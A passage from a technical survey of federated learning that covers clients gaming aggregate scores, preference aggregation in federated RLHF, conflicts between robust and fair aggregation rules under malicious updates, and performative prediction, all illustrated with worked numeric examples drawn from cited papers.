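A client can also bring about such distortions on purpose. Let the three hospitals take equal numbers of steps again, so that training settles at 4, and let hospital 3 want a model closer to its own best value of 12. It has several ways to get one:

- It can take 40 steps per round while the others take ten, which moves the result to 8.
- It can register two of its sites as separate clients with a full weight each, which moves the result to 6.
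- It can train as if its best value were 36, which moves the result to exactly 12.

Leaving is less useful to Hospital 3, because the result then falls to 0. It can only threaten to leave, and the threat works only if the others want its data. Hospitals 1 and 2 can also respond by exaggerating in the opposite direction, and the outcome then depends largely on who exaggerates most.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, model a federation as a game in which clients decide each round whether to take part, how to train and what update to report. The coordinator sees only test scores, not these decisions, and bases rewards, audits and sanctions on the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish the score M from the welfare W, which is how well the model works for the intended population. A client games the score if it changes its behaviour in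 a way that raises M but not W.

They propose three indices to monitor:

- The manipulability index is the largest increase in the score that a single client can achieve per unit of increase in welfare. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
- The Price of Gaming is the share of welfare that gaming destroys. If welfare is 0.80 when all clients behave honestly and 0.72 when they game the score, the price is 10 percent.
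- The Price of Cooperation is the relative change in welfare when several clients coordinate. It is positive if they share useful calibration data, for example, and negative if they collude against the others.

Nobody can compute these indices exactly for a real federation, because they range over everything clients might do. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating them in a test environment. The operator first runs the system with honest clients, then replaces some of them with clients programmed to maximize the public score, and records how score and welfare change. The test covers only the manipulations the operator has thought of, so the true manipulability may be higher than the estimate.

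Kim and colleagues look for a penalty high enough to stop harmful gaming but low enough to keep useful cooperation worthwhile. If gaming earns a client 10 more than honest training and raises its expected number of detected violations by 0.4, a penalty above 25 per violation removes the incentive to game. This works only if audits catch gaming more often than honest behaviour. Kim and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their further claim that the highest penalty compatible with useful cooperation is never below the lowest penalty that stops gaming. If the only useful form of cooperation earns its members 2 each and raises each member's expected number of detected violations by 0.2, a penalty above 10 ends it, but gaming remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches 25. The federation would then have to choose between tolerating some gaming and losing the cooperation.

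One proposed response is to switch automatically to another aggregation rule when warning signs become critical. The switch may be justified, but it changes the objective without anyone deciding to do so at the time. The proposals have so far been tested in simulations and on a small image-recognition task.

Welfare also depends on whom the model is meant to serve, which is a harder problem. If the federation has declared that each hospital counts equally, hospital 3 is gaming when it pulls the model towards 12. But hospital 3's patients may be the ones who most need a better model, and its doctors may believe that the declared weights are wrong. No index can settle that disagreement, but if the federation published the weights in advance, others could see when a client departs from them.

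### Preference training and whose values count

Such disagreements are sharper when a federation trains a language model on human preferences. In the hospital example, all parties want accurate predictions, but groups of people can want opposite answers to the same question. Suppose three groups score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and another answer 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A rule that maximizes the average score selects the first answer, while a rule that maximizes the worst-off group's score selects the second.

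*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four such rules, treating each country in the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys as one client. A small language model, Gemma-2-2B, predicted either the distribution of a population's answers to a survey question or its ranking of the options. Each country scored the outputs locally and returned only the scores. The server then combined the scores into a single reward using their average, minimum or maximum, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. For two groups with past scores of 0.7 and 0.8, the adaptive rule would give the first about 73 percent of the weight and the second about 27 percent.

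The table shows results for one ranking task. The score gives credit for each option in the right position, with more credit for the top positions. The fairness index is 1 when all countries get the same score.

| Rule | Average score | Score of worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
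| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Plain averaging did best for the worst-served country in this task, according to Srewa and colleagues' own figures, although they write that the adaptive rule did. In some of the other tasks, the two rules gave nearly identical results, probably because the adaptive rule reverts to plain averaging whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9. In the tasks that used cosine similarity as the reward, the index was already 0.97 before preference training began, so the adaptive weights may never have been used.

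A follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), raised that threshold to 0.99 and tested three small models on both the global surveys and surveys of American demographic groups. The adaptive rule now did better. Gemma-2-2B's predictions of how each country's answers were distributed scored 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the worst-served country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all tests, the worst-served group's score was up to 28 percent higher than under plain averaging.

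One exception was the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, for which the minimum rule achieved a higher average on the American surveys (0.823 against 0.780). Another was Llama-3.2-3B when ranking answers for American groups. There, the minimum rule scored slightly higher for the worst-off group (0.294 against 0.285) but had a lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

On the global surveys, the minimum rule did worse for the worst-served country than the adaptive rule, even though it is designed to maximise that country's reward. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the rule discards useful information from the other groups and can stall once the worst-off group improves. An operator who wants to protect a minority therefore can't rely on a rule that targets the minority's score, and has to measure how the trained model treats that minority.

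In both experiments, the surveys don't cover every question in every country, so the researchers trained another small model on the survey data to predict what each group would answer. They used these predictions both as the training reward and as the standard for the final scores, so the scores measure how well the language model agrees with the predictor. If the predictor misjudges a group, a fairer aggregation rule won't correct the error. The tasks were also all multiple-choice, and a model that predicts a group's opinions well doesn't necessarily act on that group's values in conversation.

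The averaging rule favours less populous countries. It gives Canada and India equal weight, although India has more than thirty times as many people. Weighting by population would be just as easy to program and would favour more populous countries. Under the adaptive rule, the program recomputes the weights at every training step, so nobody chooses them directly. The effective objective keeps changing even though the formula stays fixed, and anyone who later wants to know how much Nigeria's preferences counted would need the weights from every step.

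Missing clients can also have a large effect. According to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), a client often holds only one kind of preference, such as for helpful answers or for harmless ones. If the clients that prefer harmless answers have worse connections, the bias that Weng and colleagues describe would make the shared model less cautious, even if nobody changed the code or their preferences.

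Some researchers avoid the conflict by giving each client its own model. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, average a shared base model across clients but let each client keep a small private set of added parameters. They report that training came closer to a stationary point than with a single shared model, but that its accuracy in predicting each client's preferences was only "competitive". The method therefore seems to fit the theory better but has not yet shown a clear gain for users.

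Another approach groups clients with similar preferences and trains one starting model for each group. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) concludes that these group-specific starting points are not the solution. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) likewise finds that a single averaged model is a strong starting point for each client's own fine-tuning. If so, the weights in the shared average still matter. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some leanings of the model they start from, and personal models may too.

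### What a federation would have to log

An auditor needs a record of every round to reconstruct the effective objective, because totals for the whole training run hide changes between rounds. The coordinator can record some of the necessary quantities, but only the clients know the others.

| Quantity in each round | Who can record it |
|---|---|
| Eligible clients, their selection probabilities and the clients selected | Coordinator |
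| Updates that arrived, and the reason for each missing one if known | Coordinator |
| Declared weights, and the factor actually applied to each update after any filter or fairness adjustment | Coordinator |
| Version of the aggregation rule, and any automatic switch | Coordinator |
| Number of local steps, batch size, learning rate and momentum | Client |
| Number of records, and a digital fingerprint of the dataset | Client |
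| In preference training, each group's rewards and the version of the model that produced them | Client |
| In preference training, the weight given to each group | Coordinator |

From these records, the auditor can estimate each client's effective weight:

wᵢ ∝ Σₜ cᵢₜAᵢₜ

Here cᵢₜ is the factor the coordinator applied to client i's update in round t, or zero if no update arrived. Aᵢₜ is the amount of local progress in the update, which for plain gradient steps is the learning rate times the number of steps. The sum should cover recent rounds, since later training gradually overwrites the effect of earlier rounds. For the three hospitals with 10, 10 and 1 steps, the estimate gives weights of 10/21, 10/21 and 1/21. Like the derivation, the estimate is accurate only for small learning rates.

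Wang and colleagues' analysis also supplies a measure of the gap between declared and effective weights:

χ² = Σᵢ (pᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ

The χ² divergence between the declared and actual weights is 0 when they agree and 1.8 for the three hospitals. It becomes infinite if a client with a declared weight never gets an update through. The harm from a given gap depends on how much the clients' losses differ. If the same value were best for all the hospitals, the result would not change even if χ² were large.

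An auditor can determine the weights from these records, but not the losses that the weights multiply. That requires each client's data, or at least a test that the client runs on the data matching the recorded fingerprint. The records also don't protect against a client that lies about its training. If hospital 3 trains as if its best value were 36, the log still contains equal weights, equal steps and a χ² of 0, but the model settles at 12 instead of 4. To detect the lie, someone would have to repeat hospital 3's training on its actual data and compare the resulting update with the one it sent.

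## Conflicts between robustness and fairness in combining updates

A coordinator that cannot check how hospital 3 trained can still limit the damage from a false update by changing the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the updates. Robust rules discard updates that lie far from the rest. Fair rules give more weight to clients for which the shared model predicts poorly. A hospital with unusual patients often gets poor predictions and also sends unusual updates, so a robust rule may discard the updates to which a fair rule would give more weight.

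### Definitions of fairness and robustness

Client-level fairness is how evenly the shared model serves the clients. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, call one model fairer than another if its losses have a smaller standard deviation across clients. By this definition a model that is equally bad for everyone is perfectly fair, so they also report average accuracy. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, distinguish this kind of fairness from "collaboration fairness", which means rewarding clients for what they contribute. Hospital 1, with 6,000 of the 10,000 records, could cite collaboration fairness to object to a rule that favours hospital 3.

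Group fairness is how evenly the model treats groups of people, such as age or ethnic groups, regardless of which client holds their data. One common criterion, equalised odds, requires the model to detect the same share of real fractures and raise false alarms at the same rate in every group.

Byzantine robustness is training's ability to withstand clients that send faulty or malicious updates. These "Byzantine" clients may have mislabelled data, a software fault or a hostile owner, and they may coordinate with each other. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, count a training method as resilient if, with at most b such clients among n, it still ends near a stationary point of the honest clients' average loss. Their definition takes the plain average over honest clients as the goal, so a method could meet it and still serve one honest client,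 such as a hospital, badly.

### Min-max and q-fair objectives

*Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) proposed to train a model that does well under any mixture of the clients' data:

minimise over x the maximum over λ of Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ(x)

The weights λᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. If the coordinator allows all such weights, the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the client with the highest loss. Training then minimises the highest loss, so researchers also call this a min-max objective. The minimum rule that Srewa and colleagues tested on survey answers applies the same idea to rewards.

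*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) introduced a milder family of objectives, inspired by the way wireless networks share capacity. For m clients and a chosen q ≥ 0, training minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)^(q+1)/(q+1)

The gradient of this sum is (1/m) Σᵢ Fᵢ^q ∇Fᵢ, so each client's gradient is weighted by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 0 this is the plain average. With q = 1, a client with four times the loss gets four times the weight, and as q grows the objective approaches min-max. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common implementation in which each client multiplies its own update by Fᵢ^q and sends only the product.

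### Robust aggregation rules

Allouah and colleagues point out that a single malicious client can manipulate a plain average. Suppose six clients send the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 for some parameter. Without the last client, the mean would be 3. The table shows what the common rules return if the coordinator prepares for one attacker (f̂ = 1).

| Rule | How it combines the updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
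| Mean | Averages all of them | 12.5 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 3.5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 3.5 |
| Krum | Picks the one update with the smallest total distance to its n − f̂ nearest neighbours, itself included | 3 |
| Norm filter | Drops the f̂ longest updates and averages the rest | 3 |

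The definitions of the trimmed mean and Krum follow *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025). Every rule in the table except the mean and the median depends on f̂, the coordinator's estimate of the number of attackers. All the robust rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### The three hospitals under each rule

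Let the three hospitals again have equal weights, equal numbers of steps and best values of 0, 0 and 12, with the loss Fᵢ(x) = (x − eᵢ)²/2. The results follow from short calculations:

- The mean settles at 4.
- The q-fair objective with q = 1 is smallest where the loss-weighted gradients cancel, at 2x³ = (12 − x)³. This gives x = 12/(1 + ∛2), or about 5.31.
- The min-max objective is smallest where the highest losses are equal, at x = 12 − x, which gives 6.
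- The median always follows hospitals 1 and 2, which agree, and settles at 0.

The effective weight in the table is the weight that hospital 3 would need in an ordinary weighted average to produce the same model.

| Rule | Settles at | Effective weight of hospital 3 | Loss at hospitals 1 and 2 | Loss at hospital 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 33% | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| q-fair, q = 1 | 5.31 | 44% | 14.1 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
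| Min-max | 6 | 50% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Median | 0 | 0% | 0 | 72 | 24 |

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing an objective. The fair rules lower hospital 3's loss but raise the other hospitals' losses by more in total, so the average gets worse. Under min-max, the losses of hospitals 1 and 2 more than double. Under the median, hospital 3 no longer affects the result, which would be the same if its best value were 1,200.

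In this example the median belongs to the q-fair family with q = −½, a value that the family's inventors excluded. This is because the median minimises the sum of the distances |x − eᵢ|, and each distance is proportional to the square root of the loss. A client's gradient then gets less weight the higher its loss is. The exact match depends on the simple form of the losses, but it shows that a federation can't treat the median as a neutral security measure. Switching from the mean to the median cuts hospital 3's weight from 33 percent to zero, a larger change than adopting either fair objective.

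The trimmed mean and Krum also settle at 0 if the coordinator sets f̂ = 1. The norm filter does so if training starts below 6. If it starts above 6, the filter drops hospital 1 or 2 instead, because their updates are then longer, and the model approaches 6. The starting point therefore affects which hospitals' updates the norm filter keeps.

A cleverer robust rule would not help hospital 3. Chen and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues use the same test of robustness: for every set S of n − f̂ clients, the combined update must satisfy

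‖combined update − average of S‖² ≤ κ × (mean squared distance of the updates in S from their average)

for some fixed number κ. Hospitals 1 and 2 form such a set, and their updates are identical, so the right-hand side is zero. Every rule that passes the test for one attacker must therefore return exactly their update, and training settles at 0. If hospital 3 is an attacker, this is the best model for the honest hospitals. If hospital 3 is honest, the best model by their average loss is 4. The updates are the same in both cases, so no rule that relies on them alone can give the right answer in both.

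Fair rules have the opposite weakness, in that a hospital can shift the shared model with less exaggeration. Under the mean, hospital 3 had to train as if its best value were 36 to pull the shared model to 12. With q = 1 it only has to train as if that value were 27.1, and with min-max, 24. Under the median, exaggerating has no effect.

### Why fair updates resemble attacks

The conflict becomes worse when a coordinator combines a fair objective with a size filter. With the shared model at 4, the hospitals' gradients have sizes 4, 4 and 8, so hospital 3's update is twice as large as the others. With q = 1, each hospital also multiplies its update by its loss, which is 8, 8 and 32 respectively. The sizes become 32, 32 and 256, making hospital 3's update eight times as large as the others. A filter that discards the largest update therefore removes hospital 3's, which the fair objective was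 meant to strengthen.

The coordinator cannot correct for this by dividing out the loss, since it receives only the product of the loss and the gradient. A product of size 256 could come from an honest client with a loss of 32 and a gradient of 8, or from a client with a loss of 8 that has multiplied its gradient of 8 by four.

Li and colleagues' experiments show the danger of using a fair objective without filtering out corrupted updates. They gave some clients wrong labels and compared plain averaging with TERM, a fair objective that gives more weight to high losses. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, plain averaging reached 80.4 percent accuracy without an attack and TERM reached 80.9 percent. When 20 percent of the clients had wrong labels, accuracy fell to 77.3 percent with plain averaging and 63.6 percent with TERM. The model could not fit the wrong labels, so the clients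 that had them kept high losses and TERM gave them more weight. Stronger fairness settings lowered accuracy further. Li and colleagues also tested robust rules, which either served the honest clients less evenly than plain averaging or failed to withstand the attack.

They trace the conflict to differences between the clients' data. If all the hospitals had similar patients, an honest client would rarely send an unusual update, and a filter could discard outliers without losing many honest updates. The conflict is therefore worst in federations whose clients' data differ most, which are also the ones that most need a fairness objective.

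### The FUSE experiments

Sun and colleagues measured which clients the filters reject. Their four tasks used photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) and news articles (AGNews). In each attacked round, four attackers and ten of the 100 honest clients sent updates, and the honest clients used q = 1. The seven attacks ranged from crude noise and reversed or magnified updates to small changes designed to look normal. They gave every filter the number of attackers.

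Their own method, FUSE, inspects the direction of an update as well as its size. The coordinator holds a few trusted examples of each class and uses them to compute the update that each class would produce. Suppose that there are two classes, "fracture" and "no fracture", with reference updates (1, 0) and (0, 1):

1. A hospital where 30 percent of the patients have fractures would normally send (0.3, 0.7). If its loss is 2, it sends (0.6, 1.4).
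2. FUSE finds the non-negative mixture of reference updates that fits best, here 0.6 and 1.4. The total, 2, recovers the hospital's loss.
3. If a client sends (6, 14), the total is 20. FUSE flags totals above 2.5 times the median as too large.
4. If a client sends (−0.6, −1.4), no non-negative mixture fits. FUSE uses its remaining rejections on the updates that fit worst.

The table compares FUSE with H-nobs, which filters updates by their norm, and with BOBA, which looks for class mixtures as FUSE does but doesn't account for fairness scaling. "Worst-served" means the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses. The figures cover the first 300 rounds of training and are averaged over all attacks.

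| Task | Worst-served honest updates rejected (%): H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE | Attackers' updates rejected (%): H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 63.3 | 27.1 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | 35.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 36.8 | 96.1 |
| EMNIST | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 14.3 | 99.8 |
| AGNews | 22.2 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 68.6 | 29.7 | 85.7 |

The norm filter always discards four of the 14 updates, so for every attacker it misses, it rejects an honest client's update. By this calculation, it rejected 13 to 16 percent of all honest updates, but 22 to 36 percent of those from the worst-served clients. Discarding four updates at random would have rejected 29 percent of each group. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the filter was therefore more likely than random selection to reject a badly served honest client. BOBA seldom rejected such clients, mainly because it rejected few updates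 overall.

FUSE also kept the model more accurate. Under whichever attack did the most harm, it reached 73.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next best method, FLTrust, which also uses trusted data, reached 43.8 percent, and the norm filter reached about 12 percent. For the worst-served tenth of clients, FUSE reached 63.6 percent and FLTrust 30.5 percent. On MNIST, FUSE's advantage in overall accuracy was only 3.9 points. Without an attack, FUSE was up to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative.

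The averages obscure a serious failure under one attack on AGNews, in which FUSE rejected 68 percent of the worst-served clients and none of the attackers. This attack accounted for all of FUSE's wrong rejections of worst-served clients on that dataset. Sun and colleagues note that the attack did little harm to accuracy, but the clients FUSE wrongly rejected were the ones the fair objective was supposed to help.

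The clients in these experiments also differed only mildly in loss. At a checkpoint that Sun and colleagues examined, the 90th-percentile client's loss was at most 1.3 times the median on each task. At the plain optimum of 4, hospital 3's loss is four times the median. FUSE's size limit of 2.5 would reject such a client even if its update were a perfect mixture of the classes. The low rejection rates are therefore good evidence about federations with moderate inequality between clients, but little evidence about a federation in which one hospital does far worse than the rest.

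Attackers who know how FUSE works can get around it. When they built updates that looked like plausible class mixtures, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.6 percent instead of 82.4. On the image tasks, FUSE inspects only the final, classifying part of the network, where honest CIFAR-10 updates fit the class mixtures far better than they do across the whole network. Attacks confined to the rest of the network made training collapse on all three image tasks, and inspecting every layer didn't prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10.

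FUSE needs few trusted examples. The main experiments used 20 per class, which gave 92.4 percent accuracy on MNIST under the worst attack, and a single run with one per class gave 90.3 percent. But Chen and colleagues observe that a server can't always hold representative examples, because such examples may resemble the clients' private data. The examples also define what counts as a normal update. FUSE's guarantees assume that a fracture looks the same at every hospital and that only the proportion of fractures differs. When Sun and colleagues distorted the clients' photographs, FUSE still rejected only 1.4 to 2.0 percent of honest updates, so it tolerates some violations of this assumption. If hospital 3 used a different scanner and treated a different disease, the coordinator would have to repeat this test, preferably with trusted examples from hospital 3.

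### Estimating the number of attackers

In practice, coordinators don't know how many attackers there are. Chen and colleagues prove that an underestimate can make the error arbitrarily large. Suppose two attackers send 60 and four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4. A trimmed mean set for one attacker (f̂ = 1) drops only one of the false values and returns 17.25. The attackers can push the result as high as they want by sending larger values.

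Overestimates cost less, but the loss grows steadily. With n clients, f real attackers and f̂ ≥ f expected ones, the best guarantee that any rule can offer on the squared error is proportional to

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

times the spread of the honest updates. For ten honest clients and no attackers, the factor is 1/9 if the coordinator prepares for one attacker and 2/3 if it prepares for four, which is six times as large. For the three hospitals with f̂ = 1 and f = 0, the factor is ½. The mean squared distance of their best values from 4 is 32, which gives a squared error of 16, and the median does miss 4 by exactly 4.

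Sun and colleagues found that rejecting honest updates harmed fairness more than accuracy. They left FUSE configured for four attackers when all ten clients were honest, so it rejected 40 percent of honest updates in every round. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, hardly changed on MNIST, and rose by about a point on EMNIST. But the worst-served fifth of clients kept only 53 to 79 percent of the influence that the fair objective gave them. With one real attacker on MNIST, FUSE still rejected 30 to 35 percent of honest updates. An operator that monitored only average accuracy could easily overlook the loss of fairness.

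A coordinator can instead reject only updates whose scores exceed a threshold based on the median. In Sun and colleagues' test, this reduced wrong rejections from 40 percent to between 2.8 and 5.7 percent when there was no attack. But when there were attackers, it caught only 71 to 79 percent of their updates, compared with 88 to 97 percent for rejecting a fixed number.

Random selection of clients gives coordinators another reason to overestimate the number of attackers. If 10 percent of clients are malicious and the coordinator picks one client per round, the chance of never picking a malicious one in 100 rounds is about 0.003 percent. Picking more clients per round helps, but some rounds will still contain a larger share of attackers than the federation does, so Allouah and colleagues' guarantee requires the coordinator to prepare for that larger share in every round. In an average round,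 a rule that always discards that many updates will remove some honest ones. f̂ is usually a security setting, but it also affects how much the worst-served clients count, so a federation should record it with the weights.

### A separate model for each client

Li and colleagues' reply to the conflict is that clients with different data shouldn't have to share one model. In their method, Ditto, the federation trains a shared model w* as usual, and each client k also trains its own model v to minimise

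Fₖ(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w*‖²

The client trains alone when λ = 0 and uses the shared model when λ is very large. With λ = 1, each hospital in the example ends halfway between its own best value and the shared one, which cuts its loss to a quarter. If the shared model is the mean, the losses fall from 8, 8 and 32 to 2, 2 and 8. If it is the median, hospital 3's loss falls from 72 to 18. That is less than the 32 it loses under the mean without a personal model, even though the median ignores its updates.

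The example favors Ditto because each hospital knows its best value exactly and could reach zero loss alone. A real hospital with 1,000 records has only a noisy estimate and needs the others' data. For simple linear problems without attackers, Li and colleagues show that the best λ is the variance of the noise in a client's own estimate divided by the variance of the true best values across clients. If these are 8 and 32, the best λ is ¼. Attackers lower the best λ because they make the shared model less reliable. Among the models Ditto can produce, the same λ gives both the lowest average error and the most even results.

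Li and colleagues' experiments support the argument. On pictures of clothing, with wrong labels at half the clients, Ditto reached 93.7 percent accuracy, while plain averaging reached 85.5 percent and TERM 63.7 percent. On FEMNIST, when 20 percent of clients sent magnified malicious updates, Ditto reached 61.3 percent and the shared model 31.4 percent. But clients that trained entirely alone reached 62.0 percent, so under this attack Ditto mostly protected clients from the harm of joining the federation. Li and colleagues also assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong and choose a smaller λ if it was.

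Later tests by Sun and colleagues are less favourable. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients.

| Condition | Ditto: average (%) | Worst-served tenth (%) | FUSE: average (%) | Worst-served tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7 | 68.9 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Reversed updates | 75.1 | 24.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| Magnified updates | 75.5 | 63.5 | 81.1 | 72.7 |
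| Heavy random noise | 15.6 | 5.3 | 82.3 | 73.9 |

When attackers reversed their updates, Ditto's average accuracy held up fairly well, but accuracy for the worst-served tenth fell by 44 points. Personal models thus preserved some robustness but not fairness. Ditto did better than FUSE against magnified updates on the other three tasks, so its performance depends heavily on the attack.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ditto, because the original version builds its shared model by plain averaging, and Li and colleagues had already shown that one can add a robust rule. On FEMNIST, with 10 percent of clients sending magnified malicious updates, limiting the length of updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5 to 81.3 percent. Adding such a rule brings back the question of whose updates it suppresses, though each client has less at stake because it has a personal model.

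Personal models also suit some federations better than others. In the stronger version of Ditto, each client keeps its personal model between rounds, which is easy for a hospital but of little use on a phone that trains only once. The members' personal models also don't protect a hospital outside the federation that adopts the shared model.

### Fairness to hospitals and fairness to patients

Huang and colleagues describe uneven performance across clients and poor performance for "minority or marginalized groups" as one problem. The two can occur separately, but they coincide if hospital 3 treats most of the patients from a minority, because a filter that discards the hospital's updates then also removes most of that minority's data.

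Suppose that at each of the three hospitals, 80 percent of fractures occur in younger patients and 20 percent in older ones. The model misses 10 percent of fractures in younger patients and 40 percent in older ones. Every hospital then has a miss rate of 16 percent, so the model is perfectly fair across clients by this measure, but a fracture is four times as likely to be missed in an older patient. If the hospitals' losses are also equal, a q-fair or min-max objective gives the hospitals equal weights and does nothing to reduce the gap between age groups.

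Improving fairness between hospitals can even make group fairness worse. Suppose hospital A has 50 women and 50 men with fractures, and hospital B has 100 men with fractures. The table shows the percentage of fractures missed before and after the federation adopts an objective that promotes fairness between hospitals.

| | Women at A | Men at A | Hospital A | Hospital B (all men) | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
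| Before | 20 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 23.3 |
| After | 30 | 14 | 22 | 22 | 19.3 |

The gap between the hospitals falls from 15 points to zero, while the gap between women and men grows from 3.3 to 10.7 points. If the coordinator received only one loss per hospital, it wouldn't notice the growing gap between women and men.

The experiments with Ditto and FUSE measure fairness across clients only, so they don't show how either method treats groups within a client. When the clients are phones, each client is usually one person and a group is a set of clients. Protecting the worst-served phones may help a disadvantaged group, but only if its members are among the worst served. A federation of hospitals that wants to protect older patients would have to name them as a group in advance and ask each hospital to report the model's loss on them separately. At a small hospital, that loss might come from a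 handful of patients, so it would be unreliable and could reveal information about individuals.

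## How retraining changes the objective over time

The calculations so far treated each client's data as fixed. But once a model is in use, its predictions can alter the data its operators use to train the next version. The function that training minimises can then change with every update, even if nobody changes the loss, the weights or the list of participants. Operators can also change the reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

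### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, because they influence the outcome they are about. Let D(x) stand for the data that result when the operator uses a model with parameters x. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

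PR(x) = average of ℓ(z, x) over outcomes z from D(x)

Ordinary retraining minimises something else. It takes the data that the current model xₜ produced and finds the best model for those data:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises the average of ℓ(z, x) over outcomes z from D(xₜ)

Suppose the bank's model has one parameter x, the default rate in percent that it predicts for a class of borrowers. The bank charges higher interest when x is higher, which leads to more defaults, so the actual default rate z averages 10 + 0.5x. The bank's loss is (z − x)²/2 + 2z, where the first term penalises inaccurate forecasts and the second penalises defaults.

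1. The bank starts with x = 0, and 10 percent of borrowers default.
2. It retrains on these data. The best forecast for them is their mean, so x becomes 10. The term 2z has no effect on this choice, because no forecast can undo defaults that have already happened.
3. The forecast of 10 raises interest rates, and 15 percent now default. The next version predicts 15, and the one after that 17.5.
4. The forecasts settle at 20, where the predicted and actual rates agree.

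The table gives the average loss at several forecasts, leaving out a constant for the random variation in z.

| Forecast x | Actual default rate | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from defaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 16 | 18 | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Perdomo and colleagues call a model like x = 20 performatively stable because retraining returns the same model. The performative optimum is x = 16, which minimises PR(x) = (10 − 0.5x)²/2 + 20 + x. The slope of PR is zero where 10 − 0.5x = 2. If the bank raised the weight on defaults from 2 to 5, the optimum would fall to 10, but retraining would still end at 20. The coded objective includes the harm from defaults, but training does nothing to reduce it in any round.

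The optimum would require the bank to knowingly predict 16 percent when 18 percent will default. The bank could instead keep its forecasts accurate and let them affect interest rates less. If each predicted point added only 0.25 points to the default rate, retraining would settle at 13.3 percent with a loss of 26.7, well below 38. The bank would give up some interest income, which this loss does not include.

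Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes with the parameters or the data. In the example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 1, so the distance to the stable forecast halves each round. If the default rate were 10 + 1.5x, the forecasts would run 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep rising until nearly everybody defaulted. Forecasts can also oscillate when people's responses make them wrong. If a navigation app predicts a delay of x minutes and drivers avoid the road so that the actual delay is 10 − x, forecasts that start at 0 will alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

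The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters, and also looks for stable models by repeated retraining. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is at most 2Lε/γ from the optimum, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this distance can be large. Methods that aim for the optimum need an estimate of how the data change in response to the model, and a bank that has only used one forecast at a time has little evidence about that.

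An experiment can provide such evidence. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes to assign yes-or-no predictions to people by coin flip and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference shows that the predictions themselves affect outcomes. A bank could adapt the test by randomly assigning forecasts of 10 and 20 percent. Default rates of 15 and 20 percent would then reveal the slope of 0.5. However, some borrowers would pay more interest because of a coin flip, and in medicine a random prediction could do serious harm.

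Accuracy on new data can't replace this test. At x = 20 the bank's forecasts are exactly right, and its own interest rates caused half of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies prediction rules that shape outcomes and still produce valid forecasts. Data from existing users can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. An app that retrained on its own users would then look increasingly accurate while becoming less suited to everyone else.

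### Users who leave

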